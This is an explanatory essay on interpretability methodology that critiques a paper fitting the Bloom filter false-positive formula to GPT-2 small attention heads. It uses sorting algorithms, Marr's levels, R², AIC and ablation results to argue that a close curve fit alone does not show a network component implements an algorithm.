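# When a Close Fit to a Textbook Formula Shows That Part of a Neural Network Implements the Algorithm

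## What it means to say that part of a network implements an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, which aims to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. A network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to look for it afterwards. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) sort the methods for doing this into observation, which leaves the network unchanged, and intervention, which alters part of it to see what happens.

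Textbook formulas describe how the error rate or running time of certain algorithms changes as the task grows. A researcher who measures the same quantity in part of a network and finds that it follows the formula may conclude that the part runs the algorithm. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026), for example, fits the error formula of a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set, to the behaviour of one small unit of a language model. Whether such a conclusion is sound depends partly on what the unit is and partly on what "runs the algorithm" means.

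### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at every position and adds the result back in. Every position therefore has one running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and later layers receive the sum of everything that earlier layers added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

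A layer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

An attention head multiplies the running vector at each position by three matrices of learned weights. This gives three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, each with 64 entries in GPT-2 small. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier position: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is one score per position. The head divides the scores by the square root of 64 and passes them through the softmax function, which raises the number e to each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that sum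 to 1. Scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Finally the head averages the value vectors with those weights, and another matrix converts the average into a full-length vector to add to the residual stream. In the usual notation the averaging step is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Queries and keys settle which positions a head draws on, and values settle what it copies from them. Take a sentence from Balogh's tests, "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine." If a head's queries and keys give high scores to identical tokens, then at the second "doctor" most of its weight may fall on the first.

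A component is an identifiable part of a network, such as a head, a layer or a group of neurons. To find out whether a model relies on a component, researchers use ablation, which means running the model with the component's contribution removed and measuring how the output changes. They can replace the contribution with zeros or with its average over a sample of ordinary text. Balogh treats the average as the more principled choice. Later layers were trained with the component's usual contribution present, so suddenly replacing it with zeros can disrupt them for reasons that have little to do with what the component computes. Both kinds of ablation measure how much the component matters to some behaviour, but don't show how it produced its contribution.

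### Same output, same curve, same steps

Suppose someone passes a shuffled row of numbered cards through a hatch and gets it back in order. The sorter on the other side might use selection sort, which finds the lowest card, swaps it with the leftmost card, and repeats this with the remaining cards. Or the sorter might use merge sort, which splits the row in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards. Both methods produce the same finished row, so someone who sees only the rows can claim only that the sorter gives the same outputs as selection sort.

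The two methods make different numbers of comparisons. Selection sort compares n − 1 pairs of cards to find the lowest of n, then n − 2 to find the next, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. That makes 45 comparisons for ten cards and 4,950 for a hundred. Merge sort needs at most 25 and 573. An observer who could count comparisons at several row lengths would soon know which of the two methods the sorter was using, and could make the stronger claim that its number of comparisons grows with row length exactly as selection sort's does.

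However, bubble sort also produces that curve. In its simplest form, the sorter sweeps along the row, compares each card with its neighbour and swaps any pair that is out of order. The first sweep takes n − 1 comparisons and moves the highest card to the right-hand end, the second takes n − 2, and the total is again exactly n(n − 1)/2. Bubble sort and selection sort differ in the state of the row along the way. Given 3, 4, 1, 2, selection sort has 1, 4, 3, 2 after its first round, and bubble sort has 3, 1, 2, 4. The strongest claim, that the sorter goes through the same steps as the algorithm, requires evidence about these intermediate states.

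Part of a neural network implements an algorithm when it carries out the algorithm's steps in internal states that correspond to the algorithm's variables. This is a stronger claim than a behavioural match, which is agreement in outputs, errors or costs without evidence about internal steps. Balogh makes the same distinction, describing his results as behavioural and declining to infer from them that the heads implement a specific algorithm.

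Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing machine, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, because addition is the operation that satisfies ordinary expectations about a bill, such as that the order of the goods doesn't change the total. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, perhaps Arabic numerals and the method of carrying taught in school. The bottom level is the physical device, whether gears or transistors. Several algorithms can perform the same task, and several devices can run the same algorithm. The three sorting methods are the same at the top level but differ at the middle level, and a claim that part of a network implements an algorithm is a claim about the middle level.

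Cognitive psychologists have a related pair of terms. According to the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and basic operations. To look for evidence of strong equivalence, psychologists compare which problems are hard for a person and for a model, what mistakes each makes, and which intermediate states each passes through. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared intermediate states in 1972. They had a participant think aloud while solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit, and charted 238 states of his reasoning. From the chart they built a program with 14 rules, which reproduced about 80 per cent of what they had charted.

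Newell and Simon had to reconstruct those states from speech. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that no evidence of these kinds can decide between rival computational models unless the types of state in a model correspond to types of state in the brain, and that psychologists therefore have to study the brain as well. This is much less of an obstacle with a neural network, because a researcher can record every number the network computes.

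*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input always explains the output in some sense but is rarely concise or illuminating. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), without some interpretation of the network's internal states, Marr's middle level applies only trivially: the vectors are the representation and the network's own arithmetic is the algorithm. Every network implements an algorithm in that sense, so saying that a component implements bubble sort is informative only if some of its states represent the items being sorted and change as bubble sort would change them. Formal accounts of implementation express this requirement as a causal mapping from the network to the algorithm.

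### How a formula is fitted to measurements

A theoretical curve is a formula, derived from theory, for how an algorithm's error, output or amount of computation changes as some quantity varies. Most such formulas have free parameters, which are numbers that an observer chooses to make the formula match the data. The formula for the number of comparisons selection sort makes on n items, n(n − 1)/2, has none. But if an observer can time the sorter and does not know how long one comparison takes, the predicted time is t × n(n − 1)/2, where t is a free parameter.

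The usual method of choosing is least squares. At each measured point the residual is the measured value minus the value that the formula gives. A program searches for the parameters that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, and the researcher then reports the quality of the match as

R² = 1 − (residual sum of squares)/(total sum of squares)

where the total sum of squares adds up the squared distances of the measurements from their own average. An R² of 1 means that the curve passes through every point. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than a flat line drawn at the average.

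A hypothetical component gives wrong answers on 9, 19, 31 and 40 per cent of trials when its input holds 10, 20, 30 and 40 items. Under one theory, the error rate for n items is a × n. Least squares gives a = 1 percentage point per item. The formula's values are then 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the residuals are −1, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 3. The measurements average 24.75, and their squared distances from that average sum to 552.75. R² is therefore 1 − 3/552.75, or about 0.995.

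That figure is high partly because the data cover a wide range. Misses of one percentage point are small beside error rates that climb from 9 to 40, but the same misses would give a much lower R² if the rates climbed only from 9 to 12. R² can also be high when the curve has the wrong shape. The engineering statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST therefore tells readers to plot the residuals. If the curve is adequate, they scatter above and below zero without any systematic pattern, and neighbouring residuals do not tend to share a sign. But even a faultless residual plot shows only how the points lie relative to the curve, not what process produced them.

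### The inference and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the reasoning from a fitted curve to an algorithm runs as follows.

1. If the component implements algorithm A, its measurements will follow theoretical curve C.
2. The component's measurements follow C.
3. Therefore the component implements A.

This argument is logically invalid, because both premises can be true when the conclusion is false. For example, an observer might count n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, matching the formula with an R² of exactly 1 and no free parameters, and conclude that selection sort is running when it is bubble sort. The argument also needs the premise that no other plausible mechanism would have produced C. A rival mechanism is a different process that would produce the same measurements, so this premise means that there are no serious rival mechanisms.

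Even then the conclusion is only probable, and Bayes' rule shows how probable. The odds in favour of A after seeing the curve equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(C | A) / P(C | not A)

which is the probability of the curve if the component implements A, divided by its probability if the component does something else. Suppose the first probability is 0.95. If the alternatives would produce such a curve one time in twenty, the observation multiplies the odds by 19. If they would produce it four times in five, it multiplies them by about 1.2, which is hardly worth the experiment. R² appears in neither case. A better fit can sharpen the description of C, but the lower probability has to come from knowledge of the rivals.

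*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point in the language of causal inference, using the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that a researcher's available measurements cannot tell apart. Selection sort and bubble sort are in the same class for an observer who counts only comparisons. An observer who also counts swaps can distinguish them, since on the list 3, 4, 1, 2 selection sort makes two swaps and bubble sort makes four. A second behavioural measurement is therefore sometimes enough to distinguish rival algorithms without examining the system's internals, provided that someone has thought of the rival and worked out where its behaviour would differ.

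Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s are a famous case of this inference in psychology. Participants memorised a short list and then judged whether a test item had been on it. Their response times rose in a straight line with the length of the list, as they would if people checked the items one at a time. Sternberg also considered a search that stops as soon as it finds the item. That search should make the slope for items on the list half the slope for items not on it, but the participants' times did not show this difference. His data were also evidence against a significant class of parallel models, in which people check all the items at once. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, credits this work with leading psychologists to firmly associate straight lines with one-at-a-time search, although theorists later constructed other parallel models that could mimic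 serial ones.

New plausible rivals can also appear long after the measurements are made, weakening the evidence even though the data haven't changed. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that many pieces of evidence for symbolic algorithms in human thought are no longer convincing, because modern neural networks now exhibit similar behaviour.

Error curves are still worth measuring. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information, and he took such behavioural evidence to bear directly on the middle level. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Perceptual experiments convinced them that the brain does not use it, and similar experiments provided the best evidence that their second algorithm was roughly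 right. The rejection was logically stronger than the support, because if premise 1 is true and the measurements clearly depart from C, the component does not implement A, whatever the rivals may be.

Free parameters make a close fit weaker evidence that part of a network implements an algorithm. A formula with two or three of them can produce a whole family of curves, and only measurements that no curve in the family can match count against the algorithm. Roberts and Pashler therefore ask, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, what results a well-fitting theory could not have fitted.

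## The Bloom filter formula fitted to attention heads

Burton Bloom devised the Bloom filter in 1970 to check whether an item belongs to a set without storing the items themselves. The filter needs little memory, but it sometimes returns "yes" for an item that is not in the set, and the rate of these false positives rises along a known curve as the set grows. Balogh's February 2026 paper reports that the errors of one attention head in GPT-2 small follow this curve. The paper also withdraws the same claim about another head, whose fit had looked almost as good.

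### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter consists of an array of m bits, all 0 at the start, and k hash functions. Each hash function maps any item to one of the m positions in the array. The position looks random but is always the same for the same item. To insert an item, the filter computes the item's k positions and sets the bits there to 1. To check whether an item was inserted, it computes the item's k positions and returns yes if all the bits there are 1 and no if any of them is 0.

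In a Bloom filter with ten bits and two hash functions, inserting "doctor" might set bits 2 and 7 to 1, and inserting "patient" might set bits 4 and 7. If "medicine" hashes to 3 and 7, the filter correctly returns no because bit 3 is still 0. If "physician" hashes to 2 and 4, the filter returns a false positive, because "doctor" set bit 2 and "patient" set bit 4. False negatives cannot happen, because inserting an item sets all of its bits to 1 and nothing sets them back to 0.

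Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, derives the false positive rate on the assumption that each hash function picks positions independently and uniformly. One hash computation misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m. Inserting n items takes kn computations, so the bit is still 0 afterwards with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is close to e^(−kn/m) when m is large. The expected share of 1s in the array is therefore about 1 − e^(−kn/m), and in a large array the actual share is almost always very near that. A new item gets a yes only if all k of its positions hold a 1, which gives

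p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For a filter of 64 bits with two hash functions, p is about 2 per cent after 5 items, 22 per cent after 20, 62 per cent after 50, 91 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 180.

*A Case for Partitioned Bloom Filters* (2020) attributes this standard analysis to Mullin and notes that the resulting rate is approximate. Bloom's own formula was (1 − (1 − k/m)^n)^k, for a filter in which each item's k positions are all different. The two formulas give nearly the same values for large arrays but can differ noticeably for arrays of a few bits.

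### Finding the heads

Balogh looked for heads that detect whether the current token has appeared before. Using 100 triplets of matched sentences, he compared how strongly each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads attends to an earlier word when that word is repeated and when a different word, such as a synonym, appears instead. He scored the heads on selectivity (attention to repeated tokens divided by attention to non-repeated ones), how often they missed a repeat, and how much they also responded to synonyms. With so many heads tested, a few will stand out by chance, so he divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 144.

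Four heads stood out for their selectivity: L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0, named by layer and head, both counted from zero. Their selectivity ranged from 51 to 146 on the constructed sentences, and from 15 to 54 on 761 passages of Wikipedia text containing 35,998 pairs of repeated tokens. Control heads from the same layers scored 0.6 on the Wikipedia text. Balogh found similar heads in three other models: 3 in GPT-2 medium, 27 in GPT-2 large and 4 in Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family.

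Many mechanisms could make a head attend to repeated tokens, so the comparison with a Bloom filter depends on how the head's errors grow. Balogh put increasing numbers of distinct tokens before a test token that had not appeared among them. He counted a false positive whenever more than 0.1 of the test token's attention went to this earlier text, called the prefix.

### The fit that Balogh withdrew

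At first L3H0 was the strongest candidate for a Bloom filter. Its false positive rate rose with the number of distinct tokens, and the Bloom filter formula fitted the rise with an R² of 0.99, m = 59 and k = 2.16. The fitted m was close to 64, the number of entries in each of the head's keys, so it seemed to measure a real property of the head. When Balogh repeated the analysis on different hardware, R² hardly changed, but m fell to 52.

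He also fitted at least four rival curves and compared them by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. For a least-squares fit to N measurements with q free parameters, this is

AIC = N ln(RSS/N) + 2q

where RSS is the residual sum of squares. A lower value is better, and the second term penalises a curve for each parameter it uses. The Bloom filter formula won by more than 11 points. By the usual reading, a gap of 11 makes the better curve about e^(11/2), or 245, times as likely as its rival.

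But in this test, prefixes with more distinct tokens were also longer. Balogh therefore ran a version in which every sequence was 200 tokens long, whatever the number of distinct tokens. The last row of the table below gives the formula's values for a 64-bit filter with two hash functions.

| Distinct tokens | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H5 | 0–4% | 0–4% | 0–4% | 0–4% | 0–4% |
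| L1H11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L3H0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Control heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64-bit filter | 2% | 22% | 62% | 91% | 99% |

L3H0's curve disappeared when length was held fixed. The head gave a false positive on every trial, as the control heads did, and Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends broadly to earlier tokens.

Sequence length was a confound because it changed along with the number of distinct tokens. As length varies, even a head that ignores which tokens are in the prefix can produce a smooth curve. In an invented example, each prefix token has a weight of 1 before the softmax divides by the total, and the new token's own position has a weight of w. A prefix of n tokens receives n/(n + w) of the attention, which exceeds the threshold of 0.1 when n is greater than w/9. If w varies from trial to trial between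 45 and 1,620, some trials cross the threshold at 5 tokens and others only at 180, so the false positive rate climbs gradually over the whole tested range. At a fixed length of 200 tokens, every trial exceeds the threshold, however few distinct tokens there are. This example reproduces both of Balogh's results for L3H0 without anything resembling a stored set.

The AIC comparison could not have revealed this. It ranked curves by how well they fit one set of measurements, in which length and the number of distinct tokens rose together. All the curves used the same horizontal axis, so comparing them could not show which of the two quantities that axis stood for.

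### The heads that remained

Balogh argues that the reclassification strengthens the case for the other three heads, since they passed the test that L3H0 failed. Passing the test rules out sequence length as the cause of L1H11's curve, but L0H1 and L0H5 passed because they showed no Bloom filter curve.

The two heads have error rates of 0 to 4 per cent at 180 distinct tokens, far too low for a classical 64-bit Bloom filter. The formula predicts 94 per cent for a filter of that size, even with one hash function, the best whole number. A filter would need about 1,200 bits for a rate of 4 per cent. Balogh calls the two heads high-precision membership filters that exceed the classical capacity. A simpler reading is that the formula doesn't apply to them. A Bloom filter fills up because all its items share one array of bits, whereas a head has a separate key for every earlier position, and the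 entries in each key are real numbers.

Only L1H11 still matches the formula, with an R² of 1.0, m of about 5 and k = 0.86. With m = 5, the formula gives 62.3 per cent for 5 tokens and 97.2 per cent for 20, very close to the measured 62.7 and 97.3. But three of the five measurements are at the ceiling, which leaves only two informative points for fitting two free parameters, and other two-parameter curves can pass through the same points.

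The fitted values are also hard to interpret as parts of an algorithm. A filter must have a whole number of hash functions, so it can't have 0.86. With one hash function and five stored items, a real filter would have an average false positive rate of 67 per cent if it had five bits and 60 per cent if it had six. The formula gives 63 per cent for the five-bit filter because it replaces (1 − 1/m)^(kn) with e^(−kn/m), which is a poor approximation when m is this small.

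A more serious difficulty is that L1H11 still distinguished repeated tokens from new ones in Wikipedia passages with more distinct tokens than the fitted filter could handle. Once all the bits of a Bloom filter are 1, it answers yes to everything, and by the capacity test L1H11 is nearly full at 20 distinct tokens. The passages ran to as many as 256 tokens, and most of them presumably contained far more than 20 distinct ones, yet L1H11 gave earlier copies of a token 22.6 times as much attention as it gave to non-repeated positions. The capacity test misses this because it records only whether the total attention to the prefix passes 0.1, not where in the prefix the attention goes.

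### False positives for similar words

A classical Bloom filter's false positives don't depend on meaning. A filter that has stored "doctor" is no more likely to accept "physician" than "sulfur". Mitzenmacher explains that the false positive rate is the same for any set of new items chosen independently of the hash functions.

Balogh tested whether the same is true of the heads. He took 100 target words and put each one twice in a sentence, such as "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed". He then replaced the second occurrence with words at ten levels of cosine similarity to the target. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For "chapter", the replacements included "sections" at 0.9, "trilogy" at 0.5 and "sulfur" at 0.1. With exact repeats,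 synonyms and unrelated controls, there were 1,284 sentences. He counted a false positive when the replacement word triggered attention above 0.1.

| Head | Attention at similarity 0.9, as a share of that for an exact repeat | False positives at 0.9 | False positives at lower similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 17% | 37% | 0% by 0.5 |
| L0H1 | 44% | 58% | 0% by 0.4 |
| L3H0 | 53% | 59% | 0% by 0.4 |
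| L1H11 | 50% | 85% | 1% at 0.4 |

For every head, false positives became rarer as similarity fell. Balogh concludes that the heads resemble distance-sensitive Bloom filters, which Adam Kirsch and Michael Mitzenmacher described in 2006. These filters use hash functions that tend to send similar items to the same position, and they test whether an item is close to some member of the set. In this account, L0H5 detects near-exact repeats and L1H11 responds to a wider range of related words, so together the heads give the model information at several levels of precision.

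The change of algorithm makes the earlier fit weaker evidence. The formula that matches L1H11 assumes that hash functions scatter items uniformly, regardless of similarity, and the similarity test contradicts that assumption. If the head is a distance-sensitive filter, its error rate depends on which new tokens the experimenter presents as well as on how many tokens are already in the prefix, and the fitted m is no longer a capacity in the classical sense.

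The decline with similarity also doesn't distinguish membership testers from other heads, because L3H0 shows it as clearly as the rest. Attention scores are dot products, as Balogh notes, so a head that gives a high score to two identical tokens will usually give a fairly high score to two tokens with similar vectors. Almost any head that matches tokens by content should show this pattern.

### Duplicate-token heads

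Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already found repetition-detecting heads in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how the model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then breaks off as John is giving something to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible for the model's answer. Two of these attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, which helps later heads avoid it. They called these two "duplicate-token heads", and Balogh labels them L0H1 and L3H0.

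Balogh checked the overlap by ranking all 144 heads on a duplicate-token score. L0H5 came first, L0H1 second and L1H11 fourth. He therefore claims only to describe known heads in a new way, as general membership filters with measurable capacities.

L3H0 came 50th, which Balogh takes as confirmation that it is not a strong duplicate-token head. Wang and colleagues, however, had found both L3H0 and L0H1 among the top three heads. They gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much attention each token in the copy gave to its original. The two rankings presumably differ because they come from different inputs or scoring rules. Balogh's new label is also hard to reconcile with his own Wikipedia results, in which L3H0 gave repeated tokens 15.4 times as much attention as non-repeated ones. The fixed-length test shows that L3H0's capacity curve was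 an artefact, but it doesn't rule out that the head responds to repetition, and the random-token and Wikipedia results suggest that it does.

Balogh's evidence that his three heads are more general than duplicate-token heads is fairly weak too. He reports a generalisation index of 0.70 for them, against 0.49 for the other heads in the top 15 of his ranking, and 2.8 times as much attention to repeated words that are not names. But his three heads hold three of the top four places in that ranking, so the heads he compares them with are mostly ones that respond less to duplicates. Wang and colleagues had also already shown L0H1 responding to repetition in general, since the random tokens they used were not restricted to names.

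### What happened when Balogh removed the heads

Balogh then ablated all four original candidates together and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. If the heads serve only to detect repetition, removing them should raise perplexity more on sentences that contain repeats. The two ablation methods gave conflicting results.

| Method | Perplexity change with repeats | Perplexity change without repeats |
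|---|---|---|
| Output set to zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |
| Output set to its average | +9.3% | +13.0% |

Under zero ablation, the heads appear to specialize in repetition. Under mean ablation, removing them does slightly more damage where nothing repeats than where something does. Balogh relies on the mean-ablation result and concludes that the heads also help process text in general. The controls support his choice. When he ablated ten random selections of other heads from the same layers, the results varied too widely under zero ablation to give a usable baseline but stayed close together under mean ablation.

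Wang and colleagues also found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with their averages instead. Every test sentence contained a repeated name, and an average over those sentences would have preserved information about the repetition. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Something similar may explain Balogh's conflicting figures. Suppose the heads add little to the residual stream when a token is new and a distinctive signal when it is a repeat. Setting their output to zero would then do almost no harm to sentences without repeats, as he found. Replacing it with an average over sentences that include some repeats would add a faint false signal of repetition to every new token, which would worsen predictions even in sentences without repeats. The perplexity figures can't confirm this account, because they would also fit Balogh's view that the heads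 do other things besides detecting repeats.

Removing heads one at a time gave a clearer result for L3H0. Mean-ablating this head changed perplexity by at most 0.5 per cent in either kind of sentence, whereas removing L0H1 raised perplexity by 3.8 per cent in sentences with repeats and 5.6 per cent in those without. The small effect was puzzling while L3H0 was Balogh's best candidate for a Bloom filter.

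How a head detects a repeated token depends on its query and key matrices. Balogh did not analyze these weights, which he lists as a limitation of the paper. He thinks the similarity results strongly suggest that the matrices act as the hash functions, but he leaves the question open. In 2022, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had wanted to test whether the matrices of the duplicate-token heads work as a "collision detector" when applied to the vectors for individual tokens, but ran out of time.

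### A Bloom filter built out of weights

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Alex Gibson approaches the formula from the other direction, starting with weights that would make a small network work as a Bloom filter. The network receives a combination of several tokens and has to give those tokens equal probability and all others almost none. Its vocabulary is much larger than the number of entries in its vectors, so it can't reserve one entry for each token.

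In Gibson's construction, each token has a hash, which is a random subset of the vector's positions. The input vector is a weighted sum of the hashes of the listed tokens, so a position is non-zero if at least one of them uses it. A hidden layer then reduces all the non-zero entries to the same value. The resulting vector records which positions are in use, just as the bit array of a Bloom filter does. The network scores every token in the vocabulary by how many of its positions are in use. Listed tokens always get the maximum score. An unlisted token gets it only if the listed tokens happen to use all of its positions, which is the condition for a false positive in a Bloom filter.

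The error formula follows from these weights by the usual derivation, with no fitted parameters. Here m is the number of positions in the vector, k is the number in each token's hash, and n is the number of listed tokens. The positions in a hash are all different, as in Bloom's original version of the filter. The formula implies that cutting the false positive rate tenfold takes only about 4.8 more positions per listed token, if k is chosen well.

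Gibson also trained a network on the task and inspected what it had learned. The input weights fell into two distinct groups of values, so one could read off a hash for each token. The output weights had exactly the same pattern with rows and columns exchanged, as in the construction. When the network wrongly included a token, that token's hash lay entirely within the set of positions used by the listed tokens. Tokens whose hash had a single position outside that set received only a little probability.

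This is evidence about internal states, which Balogh's error curves do not provide. The weights identify the hashes, the vector after the hidden layer corresponds to the bit array, and individual errors occur where the array implies they should. Gibson still describes the explanation as incomplete, because it does not account for how close to equal the listed tokens' probabilities are in the trained network. The network is also a toy, and Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

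## How much a close fit with few parameters can show

Balogh's R² of 1.0 for L1H11 comes from only five measurements of the false positive rate, which was 62.7 per cent with 5 distinct tokens, 97.3 per cent with 20, and 100 per cent with 50, 100 and 180.

### Two informative points and two free parameters

The degrees of freedom of a fit are the number of measurements minus the number of free parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and height, so it can pass through any two points, and only a third point can show that the data do not lie on a line. The L1H11 fit, with five measurements and two parameters, nominally has three degrees of freedom but in practice has almost none, because any curve that has already reached 97.3 will come close to the three measurements at 100.

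The formula can pass exactly through any two error rates between 0 and 100 per cent, provided the second is higher than the first. For any k, some value of m makes the curve go through the first point. The curve then hardly rises after that point if k is close to zero, and is almost at 100 per cent by the second point if k is very large. Values of k in between give every rate in between.

A curve that goes through 62.7 and 97.3 and never falls must lie between 97.3 and 100 at the other three points. The worst-fitting curve of this kind stays flat at 97.3 and still has an R² of 0.98. Given the five measurements, the fit was therefore certain to look excellent, whatever the head was doing.

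Other formulas fit just as well. Engineers use the Weibull curve, 1 − exp(−(n/a)^b), to describe how the share of failed parts grows with time. Biochemists use the Hill curve, n^h/(n^h + c^h), to describe how much of a protein has bound a molecule at a given concentration. Neither has anything to do with stored sets. The table compares them with the Bloom filter formula. The last row shows the Bloom filter formula with k fixed at 1, which leaves one free parameter.

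| Curve | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H11, measured | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| Bloom filter, m = 4.94, k = 0.86 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0000 |
| Weibull, a = 5.08, b = 0.94 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0000 |
| Hill, c = 3.95, h = 2.21 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.9999 |
| Bloom filter, m = 5.07, k = 1 | 62.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.9995 |

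The Weibull formula with b = 1 and the Bloom filter formula with k = 1 both reduce to 1 − e^(−n/m), which describes any quantity whose distance from its limit shrinks by a constant fraction at each step.

### Where the high R² comes from

The rate at 5 tokens accounts for 80 per cent of the variation that R² measures here. The five rates average 92 per cent. The rate at 5 tokens is 29.3 percentage points below that average, and the others are 5.3, 8, 8 and 8 points above it. The variation is the sum of the squares of these differences.

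A rule with no curve, "62.7 per cent at 5 tokens and 100 per cent everywhere else", has an R² of 0.993. It wrongly predicts that the head has already reached 100 per cent at 20 tokens, but this error barely lowers R². Adding measurements at 300 or 500 tokens would not make the data any harder to fit, since those would presumably be at the ceiling too.

### Sampling error

An attention head is deterministic: the same tokens always produce the same attention. The measured rates still carry sampling error, because they depend on which tokens happened to be in the trials. Rates of 62.7 and 97.3 per cent are what 94 and 146 false positives in 150 trials would give. (Trials numbering 75 would also fit, with 47 and 73, and would make the errors below about 1.4 times as large.) The standard error of a rate p measured on N independent trials is

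√(p(1 − p)/N)

With 150 trials, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points at 5 tokens and 1.3 at 20, so the true rate at 5 tokens could easily be anywhere from 55 to 70 per cent.

The Bloom filter curve in the table misses both of these measurements by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a formula that described the head perfectly would normally miss by a few percentage points at 5 tokens if its parameters had not been fitted to these measurements. The curve's misses are smaller than the error in the data, which happens when the parameters have been fitted to that error as well as to the head's actual behavior.

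Suppose a second set of trials gave 58.7 and 98.7 per cent, each about one standard error from the first result. The formula would pass through those points too, again with an R² of 1.0, but k would be 1.45 and m 6.1.

### What a fractional number of hash functions means

The fitted k of 0.86 cannot be a number of hash functions, because a Bloom filter can't set or check 0.86 of a bit. If k really is 0.86, the derivation doesn't apply, and the formula is only a flexible curve that happens to come from the theory of Bloom filters, like the Weibull curve, which fits equally well. The fitted m can't be read as a number of bits either, because m counts bits only if k counts how many bits each item uses.

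A defender of the Bloom filter reading could fairly reply that the k of 0.86 may just be a noisy estimate of 1, and the data allow this. With k fixed at 1, the formula gives 98.1 per cent at 20 tokens, well within a standard error of the measured 97.3. A real filter with six bits and one hash function would have average rates of 59.8 and 97.4 per cent, also within a standard error of both measurements. This filter's R² is 0.992, lower than that of the Weibull and Hill curves, even though it is the only Bloom filter of the three.

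Two hash functions are much less likely. With two, the best m is about 6.4, and the formula gives a false-positive rate of 99.6 per cent at 20 tokens. At that rate, 150 trials would produce four or more correct rejections only about one time in 400. R² is still 0.995, which most readers would take for an excellent fit.

Fixing k at 1 makes the parameters meaningful again, but the defender must then argue for a very specific and rather odd mechanism. A filter with one hash function sorts the whole vocabulary into m groups and records which groups have appeared. L1H11 would be sorting GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens into five or six groups. If "doctor" caused a false positive for "river", and "river" caused one for "sulfur", then "doctor" would have to cause one for "sulfur", since all three would be in the same group, and a researcher could check this directly. In Gibson's toy network, by contrast,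 k needed no fitting, because one could count the positions in each token's hash from the weights.

### What AIC can and cannot correct

The Akaike information criterion relies on an approximation that holds for large samples. For small ones, statisticians add a correction of

2p(p + 1)/(N − p − 1)

where N is the number of measurements and p the number of quantities estimated from them. For the L1H11 fit p is 3, because the size of the scatter around the curve has to be estimated along with m and k. With five measurements the correction is 24 points. For the version with k fixed at 1, p is 2 and the correction is 6. For a curve with three free parameters the denominator would be zero, and the criterion has no value at all.

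The correction cannot help choose between the Bloom filter, Weibull and Hill curves, because all three have two parameters and so receive the same 24-point penalty.

A worse problem is that the least-squares version of AIC estimates the scatter in the data from the residuals. When a curve runs almost exactly through the points, the estimated scatter is close to zero, and tiny differences in fit produce large differences in AIC. With the parameter values in the table, the squared residuals sum to 0.141 for the Hill curve and 0.0032 for the Weibull curve. The difference in AIC is 5 × ln(0.141/0.0032), or 19 points, which by the usual reading makes the Weibull curve about 13,000 times as likely. Nearly all of this difference comes from the Hill curve being 0.4 percentage points too low at 50 tokens.

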